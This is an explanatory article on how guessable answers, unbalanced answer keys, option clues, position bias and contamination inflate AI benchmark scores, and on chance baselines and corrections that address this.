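# How guessable and already-known answers inflate AI accuracy and reliability scores, and how to correct for it

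## How a system with no relevant ability can look reliable

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that evaluators use to measure what an AI system can do. Each question or task, together with the rule for marking it, is an *item*. The recorded correct answers make up the *answer key*, and the score is usually the share of items on which the system's response matches the key. Readers take the score as evidence of an ability, but getting 90% of a set of medical questions right is evidence that a model knows some medicine only if a system that knew none would have scored clearly lower.

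A hypothetical test has 100 items, each a commercial contract followed by the question of whether it contains a termination clause. Most contracts do, so the correct answer is "yes" for 90 items and "no" for 10. A one-line program that ignores its input and always prints "yes" with a stated confidence of 0.9 would score 90%.

Every item here is a *fixed-answer question*, meaning that its correct answer is set before the test begins and stays the same on every run. Most items also have a *guessable answer*, which a system has a useful chance of getting right without the ability being tested. The program serves as a *no-information baseline*, a system that cannot know the answer, such as a random guesser, a constant responder or a model that isn't shown the question. Because the program scores 90%, an accuracy of 90% on the contract test is a *degenerate signal*, a good score that isn't evidence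 of ability because a system with no relevant ability can also reach it. The score doesn't show that the ability is missing either, since a competent legal model that read every contract and made ten mistakes would also score 90%.

Percentage correct can rank a forecaster with no skill above one with some skill, as it did in an early experiment in forecasting tornadoes. J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results in 1884. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools them into 2,803 forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Two months after Finley's paper appeared, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado", without studying the weather, would have been right 98.2% of the time. Yet Finley did have some skill. He correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, according to the full table reproduced in CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*,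 an Australian reference page on forecast verification. A tornado followed 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts, while tornadoes occurred in under 2 in 100 cases overall. Within six months Gilbert, the philosopher C. S. Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had each proposed a better measure. Gilbert and Doolittle both subtracted the number of correct forecasts expected by chance, and corrections for guessing in tests rest on the same idea.

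### Three things people call reliability

People call a system reliable because it is usually right, behaves the same way when rerun, or states confidence that matches its results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering practice to argue that repeatability and trustworthy confidence need their own measures. They point out that average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails on the same tasks every time from one that fails at random at the same rate. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) asks whether repeated runs of a task give the same outcome and whether the system is correct when it is confident.

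The contract program does well on all three counts. Its accuracy is 90%.

Rabanser and colleagues measure repeatability by *outcome consistency*, which is how often repeated runs on the same item end the same way, whether in success or in failure. They run each item several times, take its success rate *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the results over all items. An item scores 1 if the system always passes it or always fails it, and 0 only if the system passes it half the time. The contract program passes the same 90 items on every run and fails the same ten, so its outcome consistency is 1, the maximum. This is consistent with the formula's purpose, since Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure independent of accuracy. Their score for robustness to rewording, the ratio of accuracy on paraphrased prompts to accuracy on the originals, would also be 1, because the program ignores the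 question.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Evaluators usually sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy. All 100 of the program's answers fall into one bin, with a mean confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.9, so the calibration error is zero. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) shows that any system that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence gets an error of zero, even though that confidence carries no information about any particular question. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, contains the same warning.

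The constant confidence doesn't have to match the system's accuracy exactly. When accuracy is high, a "degenerate predictor" with uniformly high confidence can get a deceptively low calibration error, according to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026). For example, if a system is right 97% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.99, its calibration error is only 0.02.

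The program's author needed some knowledge of the answer key as a whole to choose the figure 0.9, but anyone who had looked through a few dozen similar contracts could have supplied it, and it doesn't help tell one contract from another. On the ten contracts without a termination clause, the program's confidence is still 0.9 but its accuracy is zero. Matta and colleagues conclude more generally that calibration is a property of a confidence measure together with a particular set of questions, and can fail badly on part of that set. The program lacks *discrimination*, the tendency of stated confidence to be higher on correct answers than on wrong ones, which calibration error alone does not measure.

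A program that always gives the same answer with 90% confidence will score 90% accuracy, perfect repeatability and perfect calibration if that answer is correct for 90% of the questions. An evaluator could mistake these results for three separate findings in the system's favour.

### Four routes to an unearned correct answer

There are four ways a model can answer correctly without the ability under test. It can guess correctly when there are few options, favor an answer that is correct more often than the others, use clues in the question, or repeat an answer it has already seen.

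The simplest way is luck. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a test of everyday knowledge in several languages, each question has four options, so the random baseline is 0.25. On the 3,300 questions that six languages share, a guesser can expect about 825 correct answers. Repeated runs expose lucky success fairly well. A guesser that chooses at random on each run passes any given item about a quarter of the time, and over many runs its outcome consistency approaches (2 × 0.25 − 1)², which is also 0.25. But a guesser that always picks the first option escapes that check. If the correct options are spread evenly over the four positions, it also scores 25%, with identical results on every run.

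When most questions in a test have the same answer, a system can score well by always giving that answer. In BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset in which a model judges whether single steps in a chain of reasoning are correct, most steps are correct, so always answering "correct" gives high accuracy. The experiments in *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) indicate how much this can inflate a real model's score. On the object-tracking task, the model Qwen3.5-27B received 689 earlier steps as examples, 77.36% of them correct, and then judged 462 new ones, getting 84.85% right. When the experimenters gave the correct steps as a group the same weight as the faulty ones, so that any constant answer would score 50%, the model's score fell to 69.07%. The examples may have contributed to the gap by encouraging the model to answer "correct", since models tend to favour whichever label is most common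 among the examples in their prompt.

A medical imaging model behaved much like the contract program. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) tested models on its multiple-choice questions without showing them the scans. MedGemma-4B, a model built for medical use, almost always chose "no pathology seen", so its accuracy was very high on normal cases and fell sharply on abnormal ones. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 spread their choices over the options and got lower but more even scores. Overall accuracy without the scans stayed close to the random baseline, so favoring one answer gained little on this test. The same habit would have produced a high score on a test made up mostly of healthy patients.

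Evaluators can easily check how high a system could score by giving the same answer every time. *ProtModernBERT* (2026), a paper on a language model for proteins, reports its model's results beside those of a dummy classifier that always outputs the most common label in the training data. Such a classifier gains little when the correct answers are evenly balanced. On the chest X-ray questions in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), always answering "yes" scores 48.0% and always answering "no" scores 52.0%.

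The third route is through clues to the answer, which can come from the wording of a question, the options offered with it or the habits of whoever wrote it. Balancing the answers does not remove these clues, because they can point to different answers on different items. The most striking demonstration is in *MIRAGE* (2026), which trained a text-only language model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with every image removed. The model had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On the held-out test questions, again without images, it outperformed all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison, which accept images as well as text, and beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average. It is unlikely to have seen the answers before, because the base model came out a year before the benchmark. A score above the radiologists'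 on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a system can read an X-ray, though the result does not establish that the larger models were ignoring the images, since the small model had practised on the dataset's own style of question.

The fourth route is having seen the answer before. *Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. An *exposed item* is one that evaluators know or presume the model has seen along with its answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. Web crawls pick up the benchmark's own files. Blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions contain altered versions of the problems. Question-and-answer collections used in later training stages include items similar to the benchmark's, and some developers deliberately add test items to raise a score. Paraphrases and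 translations also count as contamination, so a search for exact copies will miss some of it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes contamination as a threat to *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

Memorised answers are harder to notice than a constant "yes" because a model that remembers the answer key gives different answers to different items and repeats them on every run. It may also be justifiably more confident on the items it remembers, in which case even checking whether its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones will not reveal the memorisation. Remembering the answer is a legitimate way to succeed if the score is used to claim that the model knows trivia, but not if it is used to claim that the model can solve new problems.

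### When a settled answer does no harm

Questions with fixed answers can still measure ability. Most arithmetic questions have fixed answers. 17 × 23 is always 391, and a calculator should return 391 every time. Suppose a test asks a system to write out the answers to 100 multiplication problems, all with different answers. A program that always prints "391" gets at most one right. Now suppose the test presents the same problems as statements to confirm or reject, such as "17 × 23 = 391", and 90 of the statements are true. A program that always answers "yes" scores 90%. The answers are equally fixed in both versions, but the second is a poor test of arithmetic because a program can score well without doing any.

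Philosophers face a version of this problem with safety, a popular condition on knowledge which requires that the believer could not easily have been wrong. Roland and Cogburn, in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, imagine a broken calculator that displays "prime" for every number. Its owner enters 131,071 and believes the display. Because 131,071 is necessarily prime, the belief could not have been false, so it passes the safety test even though the calculator checked nothing. Timothy Williamson responds to such cases by looking at the method, which could just as easily have produced a false belief about something else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* describes the corresponding standard as global reliability, which requires a method to yield sufficiently more true beliefs than false ones over a range of propositions. Philosophers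 still dispute how to choose that range, and the choice matters for test-makers because the broken calculator is right 25 times on the whole numbers from 1 to 100 but 90 times on a list of 90 primes and 10 composite numbers.

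## Setting the chance level and correcting for it

The *chance level* of a test is the average score a stated no-information baseline would get. On the contract test, it is 50% if the baseline tosses a coin and 90% if it always answers "yes". A score of 95% is far above the first figure but only a little above the second, so an evaluator who reports a result as "above chance" has to name the baseline.

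### Choosing a baseline

Most evaluators compare scores against uniform guessing, which means picking at random among the *k* options and getting 1/*k* of the items right on average. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) shows that this average holds whether or not the answer key is balanced, so uniform guessing can't reveal an unbalanced key. On the contract test, a coin-tosser averages 50% however many contracts have a termination clause. Uniform guessing is the right comparison when the answers are spread evenly over the options.

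If an item has several fields to fill in, a guesser has to get all of them right. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, multiplies the guessing probabilities of the fields. It uses 1/2 for a yes/no field, 1/*N* for a choice among *N* values, and 0 for free text and numbers. An item with two yes/no fields and one four-way choice would have a chance level of 1/16, or about 6%. The zero for numbers favours the model, because some numbers can be guessed. If half the waiting periods in a set of rules were 14 days, a system that always wrote "14" would get half of them right.

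When one answer is more common than the others, the evaluator should use the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving that answer. The most common answer can be identified from training data or a separate sample. Taking it from the test's own answer key makes the baseline slightly too high, which is usually a safe error. Any subset with its own reported score also needs its own baseline, because answer frequencies can differ between subsets. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined MMLU, a widely used test with 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. It found that the correct answer was A for 23.1% of questions and D for 27.0%, averaged over subjects. Always answering D therefore scores only two points above the 25% expected from random guessing. But the share of D answers had a standard deviation of 7.8 points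 across subjects, so in a subject one standard deviation above the average, always answering D scores about 35%.

The position baseline always chooses the option position that a given model is biased toward. It matters when the test has a fixed option order and the model defaults to one position on questions it can't answer. In an extreme case, Moore and colleagues found that GPT-2, an old model, was almost always right when the answer was A and almost always wrong otherwise.

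Tests with free-form answers have no options to choose from, but they can still have common answers. The baseline for these tests is to guess the most common answer or, if the test allows more than one attempt, to guess the common answers in order of frequency.

An evaluator who isn't sure which of these baselines applies should compute them all and use the highest, because a score that beats only coin-tossing might come from always answering "yes". Using the highest baseline can hide real ability, as with the competent legal model that also scores 90% on the contract test. This caution suits a claim that a system *has* an ability. If the claim is that a system *lacks* one, such as a dangerous one, a score equal to the highest baseline is inconclusive and the evaluator needs a better test.

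### The correction and the examination rule

A *chance-corrected score* rescales accuracy so that the chance level becomes 0 and perfection stays 1. With accuracy *a* and chance level *c*, it is

(*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

On the contract test, a score of 95% is corrected to 0.9 if the chance level *c* is 0.5, and to 0.5 if *c* is 0.9. Measures of chance-corrected agreement between raters have the same form as this correction.

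Examiners have long corrected for guessing by subtracting the number wrong, divided by *k* − 1, from the number right. If a candidate gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right and 40 wrong, this rule gives 60 − 40/3 = 46.7, and the formula gives (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75 = 46.7%. The two agree whenever the candidate answers every question, because the share wrong is then 1 − *a* and both expressions reduce to (*ka* − 1)/(*k* − 1).

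The examination rule and the formula give different scores when the candidate leaves questions blank. With 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 blank, the examination rule gives 53.3, while the formula still gives 46.7% because it counts a blank as an error. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied the examination rule to 31 language models as negative marking. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1/(*k* − 1), and an abstention earned 0, so a blind guess earned 0 on average. The ranking of the models stayed close to the ranking by plain accuracy. This is expected for models that seldom abstain, because with a fixed number of options the correction only rescales accuracy linearly, which preserves the order. Weaker models such as Command-R+ did abstain often, while the GPT-5 models rarely did.

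Correcting for chance can change how scores compare when tests offer different numbers of choices. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) trained models to recognise text written by versions of themselves that store their weights at lower precision. Accuracy reached about 61% when the model chose between two texts and about 60% when it chose among three. After correction, these scores become roughly 22% and 40%. When the model had to name the precision behind a single text, also a three-way choice, accuracy reached only 38%, or 7% after correction.

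If the number of options varies within a test, the evaluator can correct each item separately. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of understanding in the audiovisual arts, sets *c* to one over each item's number of options, corrects each item's score, and then averages. A correct answer always scores 1, while a wrong answer scores −1 on a two-option item and −1/3 on a four-option item. Averaging first and correcting afterwards gives a different result. Suppose a model gets 50% on 100 two-option items and 100% on 100 four-option items. Correcting item by item gives 0.50, while correcting the pooled accuracy of 75% against the pooled chance level of 37.5% gives 0.60. Both methods are defensible, but evaluators have to state which one they used.

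Evaluators should also keep negative item scores. Raising them to zero would give wrong answers 0 and right answers 1, which is plain accuracy again. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machines, keeps negative scores and checks its arithmetic by scoring a baseline that isn't a language model the same way. The baseline should score about 0 after correction. It scored +4.3% and −0.2% on the first two levels of the benchmark and +6.2% on the third. *FactoryBench* traced the excess on the third level to one question template with too generous an error margin, which a calculated chance level would not have exposed.

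### What the correction assumes about guessing

The examination rule assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A blind guess among four options is wrong three times out of four on average, so the 40 wrong answers in the example imply about 53.3 guesses, of which 13.3 were right by luck. Subtracting those from the 60 right answers leaves about 46.7 that the test-taker knew.

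This reasoning fails when a candidate has partial knowledge. A candidate who can rule out two of the four options on every question, and then guesses between the other two, gets 50 out of 100 right on average. The rule corrects this to 33.3, as if the candidate knew a third of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest, although the candidate knew something about every question and was sure of no answer. The corrected score is a reasonable summary of how much better the candidate did than blind guessing, but not a count of the answers the candidate knew.

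Misconceptions cause the opposite error. If a model answers 60 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly, all without guessing, the rule still deducts 13.3 points for lucky guesses. This is common when the distractors (the wrong options) are good, because test writers design them to attract people who half understand the subject. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026) adapted the rule for a related reason. In its tests of how models read charts, one option could match the chart and another the facts, so it counted the distractors separately from the total number of options.

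Elimination scoring, which *Check The Scoreboard* also tried, is one way to measure partial knowledge. The model marks options as wrong and scores the share of distractors it has eliminated, or zero if it eliminates the correct answer. This method needs its own chance level because random elimination can score higher than ordinary guessing. With four options, a model that eliminates two at random keeps the correct answer half the time and scores 2/3 when it does, so it averages 1/3, compared with 1/4 for ordinary guessing. A variant that gives 1/(*k* − 1) for each distractor eliminated and deducts 1 for eliminating the correct answer brings the average for random elimination back to zero. Item response models instead estimate a guessing rate for each item from the data.

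### Testing a score against chance

Dividing by 1 − *c* also increases the standard error, by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*). For 60 right out of 100, the standard error of the accuracy is 4.9 percentage points. After correction for four options it is 6.5 points, so a 95% interval around the corrected score of 46.7% runs from about 34% to 59%. On the contract test, where *c* is 0.9, the factor is ten, and a model with 95 right out of 100 has a corrected score of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.22. The evidence that the model beats chance is as strong as before the correction, because the distance from chance and the standard error grow by the same factor. The 100 items establish little here because only ten of them separate a model that reads the contracts from a program that ignores them.

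To test a score against uniform guessing, an evaluator calculates how often a random guesser would do at least as well. The guesser's number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with *n* items and success probability 1/*k*. On 100 two-option items, a guesser gets 60 or more right 2.8% of the time, so many researchers would accept a score of 60 as evidence of some ability.

Comparing a model with a constant baseline requires a paired test, because both answer the same items and the baseline's score doesn't vary. *AusClinBench* compares pairs of models with an exact McNemar test, which counts only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. The same test works for a model and a baseline. Suppose a model on the contract test correctly answers "no" on eight of the ten contracts without the clause, but wrongly answers "no" on three that have it. It scores 95 against the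 baseline's 90, and the test compares the eight items that only the model got right with the three that only the baseline got right. A split at least that uneven would arise by luck about 23% of the time.

Developers often try many prompts and report the best result, which makes a lucky high score more likely. Yauney and Mimno argue that the best of *t* prompts should be compared with the best of *t* random guessers. If *F* is the probability that one guesser scores below the reported result, the probability that at least one of *t* guessers reaches it is 1 − *F*^*t*. For 60 right out of 100 two-option items, that probability rises from 2.8% with one prompt to 25% with ten. The best of ten guessers averages 57.5% on 100 such items. On 1,000 items, reaching that average would take more than 10,000 guessers.

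Yauney and Mimno applied this to six compressed models with about 7 billion parameters each, on 16 deliberately difficult tasks, trying up to 200 sets of examples in the prompt. The best accuracy was above the usual random baseline in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it was not above the best-of-*t* baseline. The best-of-*t* baseline may be too strict, because it assumes independent guessers, and different prompts to one model often produce similar answers. An evaluator can use the usual random baseline instead by choosing the prompt on one set of items and reporting its score on another.

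### Repeated attempts and lists of common answers

Some evaluations let a model try each item several times and count the item as solved if any attempt succeeds. Researchers call this measure coverage, or pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. It suits tasks with checkable answers, such as code with tests. On questions with few options, a model can score highly through repeated guessing alone. With four options and five attempts, a blind guesser misses every time with probability 0.75⁵, or 24%, so it succeeds at least once on 76% of items. A model with 90% coverage under the same rules scores about 58% after correction for chance.

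| Strategy with four options | Right on one try | Right at least once in five | Right all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess on each try | 25% | 76% | 0.1% |
| A different option on each try | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Always the first option (balanced key) | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Requiring a correct answer on every attempt nearly eliminates credit for random guessing. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a random guesser with five options has about a one in ten million chance of getting a question right ten times out of ten. The rule has no effect on a system that always picks the first option unless the options are shuffled between attempts.

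*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes an intermediate measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of items that a model solves in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. It proves that pass@*k* is an average of Cover@τ across τ, with weights *k*(1 − τ)^(*k* − 1). As *k* grows, the weight moves towards very low success rates. The average τ under these weights is 1/(*k* + 1), so pass@100 depends mainly on whether the model gets an item right about once in a hundred tries. For a random guesser with four options, Cover@τ is 100% up to τ = 0.25 and zero above it. Setting τ at 0.5 therefore gives that guesser a score of zero, but the system that always picks the first option still scores 25%.

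Repeated attempts can inflate scores on free-form questions too, even though uniform guessing there has almost no chance of success. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) suspected that part of the gain from repeated sampling comes from answer keys in which a small set of answers is common. Their baseline submits the *k* most common answers in the training set, without using the question. They compared its coverage with that of language models sampled *k* times, on mathematical reasoning and factual knowledge. The baseline solved more problems than some models. Other models did about as well as a mixed strategy that took 10 samples from the model and the remaining *k* − 10 answers from the list, so their samples after the tenth helped about as much as guesses made without reading the question.

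A coverage curve needs a second curve beside it, showing the coverage from guessing the most common answers in the same number of attempts. If the ten most common answers made up 35% of a mathematics test's key, the chance level at ten attempts would be 35%, and only coverage above that level would need mathematical ability to explain it. Repeated sampling can still be useful, since a model's first few samples can be far better than the same number of guesses from the list.

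High coverage also has limited value if the model can't pick the right answer from its candidates. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) tested Gemini Flash on predicting the stance a particular user would take. When the model listed several candidate stances with probabilities, the list contained the right one for 73.2% of targets. But the lists held nearly four different labels each, and when the right label was present, the model ranked it first only 34.8% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice among four labels. Listing candidates more than doubled coverage compared with asking for a single answer, but it lowered accuracy.

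### Position preferences and patterns in the examples

A model's preference for one option slot gains it nothing on average if the correct answers are spread evenly over the slots, but it can raise or lower the score if they aren't. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) moved the correct answers on MMLU questions into the slots that Claude 3 Haiku chose least often, and its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%. Losing lucky guesses explains only part of that drop. A preference can also pull a model away from a correct answer it would otherwise have chosen, so the lower figure probably understates what the model can do.

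SCOPE measures a model's preference for certain answer slots with null prompts, which ask it to choose among meaningless strings of letters. It runs about 1,000 of these and records the share of choices going to each slot as a distribution *p*. It then places the correct answer in each slot with a probability proportional to 1/*p*. If a model chooses the four slots 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, the correct answer goes there 12%, 16%, 24% and 48% of the time. A model that guesses with exactly that preference is right on 19.2% of items. Jeong and colleagues call this figure the lucky-rate and prove that it cannot exceed 1/*k* for *k* options.

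Jeong and colleagues go too far in concluding that any accuracy above 1/*k* must come from understanding the content. Their proof covers a guesser that uses position alone and has the same preference on real questions as on null prompts. It doesn't cover clues in the wording, and they accept that such surface biases may remain. Their method can also spread the correct answers unevenly across the answer slots. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet they report a lucky-rate of 0.4%, which by their formula means the correct answer is in the model's favourite slot at most 0.4% of the time. Anyone who knew this could rule out that slot and guess among the other three, scoring about 33%.

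The null prompts add calls for every model, which can be expensive with commercial systems, and SCOPE also repeats each question five times to measure consistency. In its preliminary results, hiding the option labels or shuffling the order each lowered Claude 3 Haiku's score by three points or less, but doing both lowered it from 67.6% to 23.8%. Jeong and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of shortcuts. But the two changes had little effect separately and together pushed the score below chance, which could equally mean that the model's answers were no longer in a form the marking program could use.

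Moore and colleagues propose a simpler procedure. They make four versions of MMLU, each with a different letter that is never the correct answer, and report the lowest of the four scores. GPT-2 drops from 23.1% on the original to 0.7%. Mistral drops from 39.3% to 27.3%, close to chance, while LLaMA 3 loses little more than a point. The procedure takes four runs instead of one. Moore and colleagues tested only models with up to about 10 billion parameters, without worked examples in the prompt.

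Worked examples can give away the answer even when the questions are meaningless. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built NonsenseQA from 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options and a "correct" answer chosen at random. They gave 13 open models five solved examples before each question. They then put the correct answer in the same position in the examples and the test question, and repeated this for different positions. A system that copies the position from the examples would score 100%. GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron-Cascade-8B averaged over 95%, and Ministral-3 had the lowest average, at 40%. GPT-OSS's reasoning explicitly mentioned the example answers. The results for the original answer order are less clear, because the paper gives accuracy as around 25% in its text but 34% to 99% in its results table.

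Nowak and colleagues replace the letters A to D with identical dashes and ask the model to write out its chosen answer in full. A small language model then matches that text to the most similar option. On NonsenseQA, 11 of the 13 models fell below 40% on average, though GPT-OSS-20B still scored 54%. The method added about 3% to computing time in their test, but it sometimes reduced accuracy on real benchmarks substantially. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 54.8% to 42.8% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, whereas Gemma-3-12B rose from 49.2% to 55.6%. Some of the losses may have occurred because the models could no longer use shortcuts. That explanation fits less well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Nowak and colleagues did not change the examples and GPT-OSS-20B still lost nine points.

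The new format doesn't remove position preferences, as Nowak and colleagues acknowledge, and on MMLU-Pro it barely reduced the variation in scores between answer positions. An evaluator who wants to keep the lettered format can shuffle the options independently in every example and test question, which takes no extra computation. A model that copies answer letters from the examples then scores 25% on four-option items, the same as guessing.

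## Testing whether the answer can be found without the question

The baselines so far ignore the items completely, so a model can beat them by using clues in the answer options, without needing the question. An evaluator can look for these clues by hiding a part of each item that the model should need and counting how often it still answers correctly. A *choices-only test* hides the question and shows the model only the answer options. If the options contain no clues, accuracy should stay near chance.

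### Running the control

The evaluator first decides which part of the item the claimed ability depends on. This is the question in a knowledge test, the passage in a reading comprehension test, and the image in a visual test. The evaluator deletes that part, keeps the options in their original order, and runs the same model with the same marking rule. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, removes its images and videos but keeps the same prompt, marking criteria and judge model. The evaluator then compares the resulting score with the highest baseline from the previous section.

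Hiding different parts of a test item helps show which part gives away the answer. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tests each question about an image in four versions: complete, without the question, without the image, and with the options alone. If a model scored 60% without the image but 30% with the options alone, most of its success would come from the wording of the question or from what it already knew.

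The test needs a rule for scoring refusals. Suppose a model declines to answer 40% of four-option items because it can't see the question, and gets half of the rest right. It scores 30% if refusals count as wrong, and 40% if each refusal earns 0.25, the expected score of a random guess. If a model mostly refuses, a low score doesn't show that the options are free of clues.

### What prompted models score

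In 2018 researchers found that a trained classifier could often tell whether one sentence follows from another after reading only the second. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, showed that large language models can do something similar when prompted with only the answer options. They tested four open models on MMLU, the school science test ARC, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short scene. Each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples, also without questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than the majority baseline. The largest gain was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%.

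Later models do well without the question even when they are given no solved examples. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC this way in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025). *Does Question Really Matter?* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open models on six benchmarks. One of them, InternLM-2.5-7B, scored 74.9% on HellaSwag without the question and 89.2% with it. On algebra and logic questions, whose options are often just numbers or "true" and "false", all the models stayed close to random guessing when the question was removed. Reading comprehension tests have the same weakness. *No Question, No Passage, No Problem* removed both the passage and the question, and models still beat the majority baseline on five benchmarks.

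### Training a classifier on the options

A trained classifier usually finds more clues than a prompted model, which exploits only those it already responds to, because training on an answer key can teach the classifier which kinds of option tend to be correct. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without the question. They used a benchmark's own training set if it had one, and otherwise trained on a random half of the test and measured accuracy on the other half. On MMLU-Pro, the model scored 23% with prompting alone and 41% after training.

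| Benchmark | Uniform chance | Trained on options alone | After correction for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag (a filtered HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMMU-Pro (no image or question) | 10% | 51% | 46% |

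Some of the clues are easy to spot. In a biology item from MMLU-Pro, the correct option lists six cell components and is much longer than the others. In a chemistry item about entropy, nine of the ten options end in "J/K" and the correct one is "0", so picking the odd one out gives the right answer. When Gemma 3 27B was given the question, it calculated 2.88 J/K, chose the nearest option and got it wrong.

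Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that choosing the odd one out worked well on the four-option version of TruthfulQA. The benchmark's creators responded with TruthfulQA v2, which keeps only one wrong option per question. Chandak and colleagues' classifier still got 83% on v2, though they note that having only two options may have made the task easier.

The classifier's accuracy is a lower bound on how often the answer can be found from the options alone. When Chandak and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeBERTa, an older and smaller model, it did about as well as Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA v2, MMLU and HellaSwag. On MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, it scored no better than always giving the same answer. An evaluator who had tried only DeBERTa might have wrongly concluded that the options in those two benchmarks don't give away the answers.

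### Wrong options written by a model

MMLU-Pro has more wrong options per question than MMLU, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra ones. They lowered the accuracy expected from random guessing from 25% to 10%, but the classifier's accuracy rose from 39% to 41%, probably because the correct answers and many of the wrong ones now have different writers. If the two differ in length, phrasing or level of detail, a classifier can tell them apart without knowing the subject. Some of the new options are also poor. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to audit benchmarks against a rubric for writing exam questions, and found implausible wrong options in 17% of MMLU-Pro items, compared with 7% in MMLU.

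HellaSwag also mixes correct endings written by people with wrong ones written by a model, and it had the highest choices-only accuracy in the 2024 experiments. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger therefore advised benchmark builders to produce all the text in the same way. That may not be enough, because the classifier scored 61% on a version of MMLU produced by YourBench, a tool that has a language model write both the questions and all their options from a document. This may be because a model draws the correct answer from the document but has to invent the others.

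GoldenSwag shows the danger of checking a repaired benchmark with prompts alone. Prompted models could score up to 70% on HellaSwag without the context, so GoldenSwag was selected as a subset on which such prompting worked less well. The trained classifier scored 93% on that subset, compared with 87% on the original. Filtering by prompt removes items with clues that prompted models use, but it leaves other differences between right and wrong endings that a classifier can learn. According to the BenchMarker audit, the filtering also cut the share of items with more than one correct ending from 18% to 4%. Such items probably lowered the classifier's score on HellaSwag, which would help explain why it did better on GoldenSwag.

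### Blind tests of image benchmarks

Models can also answer questions in other image benchmarks without the image, as they did with the chest X-ray questions described earlier. *MMGist* (2026) reports 66.7% accuracy from the text alone on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers expert subjects. It explains that the wording may leave only one plausible answer, or the question may ask for a fact the model already knows.

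Model outputs seldom mention that an image is missing. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 scientific questions with and without images. The models answered 35.5% correctly with the images and 21.0% without them. Only 9.2% of the runs without images included a statement that necessary visual evidence was missing. A fluent answer that includes visual detail is therefore poor evidence that a model used an image.

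Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine blind testing with training in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They split a benchmark into five parts, train the language model Qwen2-7B on the text and answers of four of them, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until every question has a score from a model that didn't train on it. Then they subtract the model's score before training. The difference measures how much a model could learn from regularities in the test, rather than what it already knew.

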